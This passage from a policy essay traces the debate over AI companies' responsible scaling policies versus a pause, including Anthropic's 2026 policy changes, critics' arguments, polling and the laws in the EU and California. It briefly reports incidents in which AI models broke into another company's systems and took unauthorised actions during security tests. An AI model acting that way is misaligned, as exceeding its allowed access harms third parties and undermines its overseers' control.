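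His main argument is that one company stopping alone would do little good. The security required at the next level might have taken years to build, and he saw no realistic way to have it ready in time without halting development or nearly halting it. Since the evidence of danger would probably still be unclear then, he expected a lone halt to make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doesn't trust anyone to turn them into a binding rule in advance. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

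The critics answered that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. One wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

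GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they also argued that the old promise had made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a published report admitting to high risk would not provoke the same reaction. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

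None of these critics was speaking for Elmore or PauseAI, but the episode supports the view that voluntary promises are weak. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic broke no rule in changing its policy, but that is little comfort to anyone who was counting on it, because the rules let the company withdraw its most burdensome promise before that promise constrained it. He also writes that he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and agrees that safety cannot be left to the companies. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, and the campaigners now largely agree on the narrow point that an RSP would not make a company stop.

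Karnofsky still thinks RSPs are useful, because a public goal that is ambitious but achievable gets people to work on it. One early result supports him. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic, which both chose the goal and judged the result, reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished in October, almost three months early.

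### A pause, or the option of one

A few months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic began to speak in favour of a pause that included everyone. On 4 June 2026 it published a post about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human help. Press accounts disagreed about the company's request. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that it was urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described the post as a call for companies to be ready to slow down.

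The second reading is closer to the text. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, so that society and alignment research could keep up. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes another passage in which the company went a little further and wrote that slowing the technology would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. Anthropic added that without global coordination, companies would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. This is close to Aguirre's argument, and Anthropic is itself an example of the kind of company it describes.

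By September Anthropic had gone further, calling in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", but it did not promise to stop in the meantime. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great. He still wanted the field to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

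### What companies have held back

No company is known to have halted its scaling because an RSP required it. But companies have delayed or restricted releases, and in 2026 two of them interrupted some of their training.

A company can hold back a release and keep scaling. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic decided Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards was too great a hacking risk for the public. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some models until its filters against misuse were good enough, and limited its own employees' use of another while it improved its monitoring. These decisions cost money and presumably reduced the danger to the public, but the company kept developing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two internal models that Anthropic disclosed in August, one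 of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for use within the company. The kind of pause Elmore wants would have stopped Anthropic from developing that model, whereas restricting its release only kept it from customers.

The interruptions to training followed accidents. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the pause covered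 only the riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on unreleased models. It lasted several weeks, and most of this training had resumed by the time the pause became public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's latest delay comes closest to what the campaigners asked for, because it applies before training starts. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that pretraining was originally due to start in November. The company had not yet begun to train the model, though some headlines called this a paused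 release. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and was not responding to any particular incident. He may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

This counts against the simplest form of the incentive argument. Anthropic had been a listed company for only eleven days when it slowed down, and no accident had forced it to. Its share sale had raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. A halt of a year or more would be a much harder test. Amodei described the delay as a voluntary step towards legislation he would like to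 see, not as something the RSP required.

In the same announcement, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which indicates how much further it would go if its rivals had to follow.

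## Whether voluntary policies block or prepare binding rules

Amodei presented Anthropic's six-week delay as a step towards legislation. Almost everyone in the 2023 dispute ultimately wanted governments to act, but they disagreed about whether company policies would bring binding rules closer or get in the way.

The critics feared that company policies with the word "responsible" in the title would reassure officials and the public, and that governments would start from what companies already do when writing laws. The laws would then govern how companies scale, and a pause would drop off the agenda because the problem would seem to be under control.

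Elmore predicted parts of this in her September 2023 essay, although she was writing about a movement that relied too heavily on insiders, not about RSPs. If people worried about AI left public campaigning to others, she wrote, "AI labs will control the narrative". She also warned that a pause might come too late, because by then the issue would be too partisan or the companies would be "too mixed up in their own regulation".

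Others applied the argument to RSPs. One commenter under Christiano's post wrote that the policies created a perception of safety without ensuring it. The commenter thought the policies supported regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, and objected to companies lobbying governments to enforce a risk framework the companies had invented.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, made a more careful version of the complaint in a comment on Hubinger's post. He accused supporters of RSPs of a motte-and-bailey, in which people promote a bold claim and fall back on a modest one when challenged. He thought a good RSP would name the tests, the results that would trigger a halt and the safeguards that would follow, with evidence that all of this would work, while the existing ones mostly promised to work things out later. He feared that policymakers would hear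 about good RSPs but get ones like those that already existed. He also argued that the chances of a moratorium depend partly on what respected groups say about it, so Anthropic and ARC Evals made one less likely each time they called it unrealistic. He was not convinced that anyone was diluting the debate on purpose.

Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, were less charitable in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published on 24 October 2023. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but supported RSPs much more loudly. As a result, they said, people kept telling the two of them that theirs was a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They complained that Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC Evals had called its own proposal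 a "pragmatic middle ground".

One commenter answered that campaigning for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. This is a good reply to the charge of lying, but it doesn't address the effect on officials, who will hear about the $15 far more often.

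The first steps from voluntary policies toward binding rules came in 2023. Before its summit, the British government asked companies to describe their policies in nine areas, one of which it called Responsible Capability Scaling. It had taken up the companies' idea, and part of its name, within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* described most of the requests as fine, but said that independent risk assessments were glaringly missing and that no company's policy was close to adequate. However, the government was only asking for information, and it had not been about to legislate for a pause.

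### The word "responsible"

Christiano himself had doubts about the name. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that very good RSPs could cut the risk about tenfold, but he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible". He saw some value in companies making the claim, because they would then have to defend it, but he didn't want the word to give people a false sense of security.

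A commenter on his post thought it would do that, and that the public would take the phrase to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. Another critic compared it with "responsible fishing policy", which implies that the fishing will continue. Aguirre suggested "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling" instead.

Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk assumes policies backed by law, so it does not apply to a company that adopts an RSP on its own. A sceptic in the same discussion found the estimate wild, expecting even a strong international treaty to lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", and that very good RSPs would require a much longer pause if making AI safe turned out to be extremely difficult.

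California's law and the European Union's code of practice later kept the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company writes down its own thresholds and protections, but dropped the word "responsible" from the name. California's law calls the document a "frontier AI framework", and the EU code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework".

### From company promises to law

Hubinger described the opposite sequence in 2023. In his scenario, AI companies first commit to stop scaling at certain capability levels. Governments see the system working and use it as the basis for binding regulation. Once researchers have tests that can verify that a very powerful model is safe, governments make those tests compulsory, and any company whose model fails them has to stop scaling. He stressed that this was one way things could go well, not a forecast.

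He gave two reasons for starting with companies. First, he said governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of firms have accepted a standard and 20% are moving ahead without it, because the solution is obvious. Second, he thought political influence grows with use. American presidents who get bills through Congress tend to find the next ones easier, and he expected early wins on AI to make later ones easier too.

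Whether influence grows with each success is one of the main points on which the two chains of argument divide. If it does, a weak RSP is a useful first step. But if governments are willing to act for only a short period, a weak measure can use up that period. Elmore's warning that a later pause might come too late assumes something like this. Hubinger's evidence about presidents does not settle the question, because a president chooses the next bill, whereas the companies that helped write the first AI rules may oppose the next ones.

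Christiano also expected RSPs to make regulation more likely. He thought they would show governments what companies could already do, build experience with testing, and make it more acceptable to say that safe development might need serious precautions. He admitted he was no expert on politics and was relying partly on his impression of what policy specialists thought. He had mostly promoted RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had believed they made regulation harder.

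Karnofsky had in mind a coalition that included people who think the risks of AI are far-fetched, people who think further scaling will help researchers deal with those risks, and people who care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. None of them would support an immediate pause, but all of them might agree that certain test results would justify one. He thought that getting agreement on the need to prepare for a pause was the most valuable step, and that people could revise the conditions later.

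He acknowledged that governments might treat RSPs as sufficient, either by not regulating or by writing the companies' policies into law. He thought the risk was fairly low. If there was strong political support for going further, governments would treat the industry's standards as a minimum, and if there wasn't, having conditional pauses in those standards would be a major benefit. But this assumes that RSPs do not affect political support. Wasil's complaint was that the way people promoted RSPs would reduce support for anything stronger.

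### Why they backed RSPs when they thought a pause was safer

Christiano and Karnofsky both wrote that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk more than RSPs would. Both wanted such a pause to cover computer chip production as well as model training. They objected to what a campaign for it would probably achieve.

Christiano thought governments were unlikely to agree to a global pause without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a halt to large training runs in the West alone might not help, because chips would keep accumulating and allow faster catch-up later, and developers might move to countries with laxer rules. Karnofsky had similar worries about a partial pause. He added that a temporary ban might end because people came to feel that the campaigners had raised a false alarm, and that AI might then advance much faster than it would have without a ban. He would probably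 have welcomed an American law against training runs larger than those of the time if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

These are reasons to prefer a well-designed pause to a bad one, and Elmore shared some of them. She also wanted the pause to be global and worried about sudden jumps in ability afterwards. Christiano even suggested that governments might require new protections before companies trained models larger than existing ones, which is close to PauseAI's demand for rules that apply before training starts. He differed from the campaigners mainly in what he thought was achievable and therefore worth his time.

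### Whether the two campaigns help each other

Elmore argued in her essay that outside pressure makes insiders stronger, and she did not want everyone to leave the inside game. Her main example came from farm animal campaigns, where she had worked before. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a company developing meat without slaughter. Meanwhile, the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. More radical activists break into farms at night to rescue animals and film the conditions. Companies are more willing to make voluntary promises to moderate groups when the alternative is worse for them.

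Several people had told Elmore that they wanted to create "a Humane League for AI", which would negotiate reforms with companies, as a better alternative to protests. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. She also argued that pressure would help insiders such as ARC Evals. With enough pressure, she wrote, AI companies might beg ARC Evals to evaluate their models instead of having to be persuaded to give it access.

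On this account, a stricter RSP would be partly a success for the pause campaign. Hubinger agreed that pause campaigners were building public support for regulation, and told Wasil he was happy to see people making strong demands. Karnofsky thought at least someone should campaign for a pause, if only to learn whether the public could be mobilised.

Outside campaigners can help insiders more easily than insiders can help them, however. A call for a global halt makes an RSP look moderate, but an RSP helps the campaign for a halt only if the policy's supporters keep saying that it is not enough. Elmore thought that insiders could also confuse the public, because most people don't expect those who fear a technology to help build it. The two campaigns complement each other as long as insiders treat what they win as a minimum, but they become rivals when officials accept it as final.

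### What the polls measured

Elmore's strategy depended on public support, and she cited several American polls to show that it existed. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 82% said that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and 76% worried about machine intelligence causing human extinction. After the open letter that spring, 58% to 61% told YouGov they supported a pause on AI research, depending on the question's framing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated that poll and found 51% support. Another poll in late August found 58% support for a six-month pause.

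The first figure bears directly on RSPs, since an RSP is a form of self-regulation. The others are weaker evidence of support for what Elmore wanted, because someone can support a six-month pause without supporting an indefinite, global one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He thought the public might support a pause on scaling, but not one that also stopped chip production for more than ten years, because it would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia and eliminate many jobs.

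More recent polls suggest that the worry has lasted. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, described in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question was about a pause, but the agreement between the parties counts against Elmore's fear that the issue would become too partisan, and the companies have apparently not reassured most people.

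Voters have also acted on their dislike of the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against data centres in nearly all local votes that November. These votes show that restrictions on AI's physical growth can win, but not that voters want a safety pause, since opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and pollution.

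### What the laws took from company policies

By early 2025, even a reviewer who thought Hubinger's post mostly reasonable doubted that his route would work. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable RSP in the time available, and noted that Anthropic itself had still not written its ASL-4 requirements. Lasting American regulation also looked unlikely. The reviewer thought that RSPs enforced through international regulation could roughly be "pauses done right", but that voluntary ones could not. Hubinger answered that his post had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible, since government action was the second step in his story. He described the post's content accurately, but its title did not distinguish voluntary RSPs from enforced ones.

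The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 into law that September. Three federal proposals were before members of Congress at the start of December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

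| | What companies must do | Who sets the limits | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Write a safety framework and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable under it | Mostly the company, with the Commission supervising | Sale or use of a model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The company | Nothing; the state can seek fines |
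| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | Submit to a new federal system of evaluations | No binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The government | Release of a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Accept government evaluators inside the company | The government | Dangerous models; capabilities that grow too fast |

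SB 53 is the clearest case of a law built on company policies. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Anthropic supported the bill and pointed out that it would formalise what leading developers already did. Hubinger wanted governments to make RSPs compulsory and to set strict conditions for them. SB 53 makes them compulsory in a weak form, but lets each company set its own conditions. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law took effect in January 2026 and did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the general promise to pause from its RSP the following month. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, a very small amount compared with what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

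The European rules are stronger. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a company that refuses to sign must show that it complies in some other way. Signatories promise not to proceed with developing or releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable under criteria they set in advance. This resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic has since dropped from its own policy. The Commission can also restrict a model in the European market or have it withdrawn, though that would not necessarily stop a company from training the model elsewhere.

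Both sets of rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, not to those that fail a test for dangerous abilities. PauseAI also wanted rules based on computing power, but as a limit on what companies could build, whereas these rules only give companies extra duties once they cross the threshold.

The federal proposals go further than any RSP. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the campaigners wanted, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Even so, these proposals count against the strongest form of the pre-emption argument, because legislators are still considering powers to stop a model three years after the first RSP. Company policies have not persuaded them that such powers are unnecessary, although Congress has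 not passed any of the proposals.

### The argument over what might have been

In the February 2026 discussion of Anthropic's new policy, Karnofsky argued that SB 53 and the European code had taken significant elements from RSPs, while campaigns for an immediate pause had made no progress. Political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, which he took as even stronger evidence against the pause campaign than against RSPs.

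A critic replied that RSPs had contributed little to the measures with the most momentum, such as legal liability for harm and moratoriums on data centres, and thought that nobody had worked out how to build a capability evaluation into law. The critic added that RSPs might also have displaced stronger measures by taking up the time of talented people who could have been explaining the danger to politicians. Karnofsky thought this greatly exaggerated the role of RSPs. The critic then lowered part of the estimate to perhaps 15% to 20% of the safety-related work at Anthropic.

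An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, shows why this question is hard to settle. It would have required developers to write safety protocols much like RSPs, but also banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. After amendments that met some of its concerns, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed the weaker SB 53 a year later.

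This sequence fits the pre-emption argument. A company with a voluntary policy opposed strong enforcement, and the law that passed relied on companies' own frameworks. But Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. He did not say that RSPs had made the bill unnecessary. SB 1047 might have failed even without RSPs, and legislators might then have had no established practice to write into SB 53.

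The view that voluntary policies block binding rules and the view that they prepare for them both predict laws that resemble company policies, so that resemblance can't show which view is right. The two views differ over what governments would have done without RSPs, and there is no comparable country where AI companies developed frontier models without them. Many other things also changed over the same period, including the American government, competition with China and the models' abilities. Better evidence would be records of officials dropping a stricter measure because companies already had policies, or adopting one because those policies had shown it was practical.
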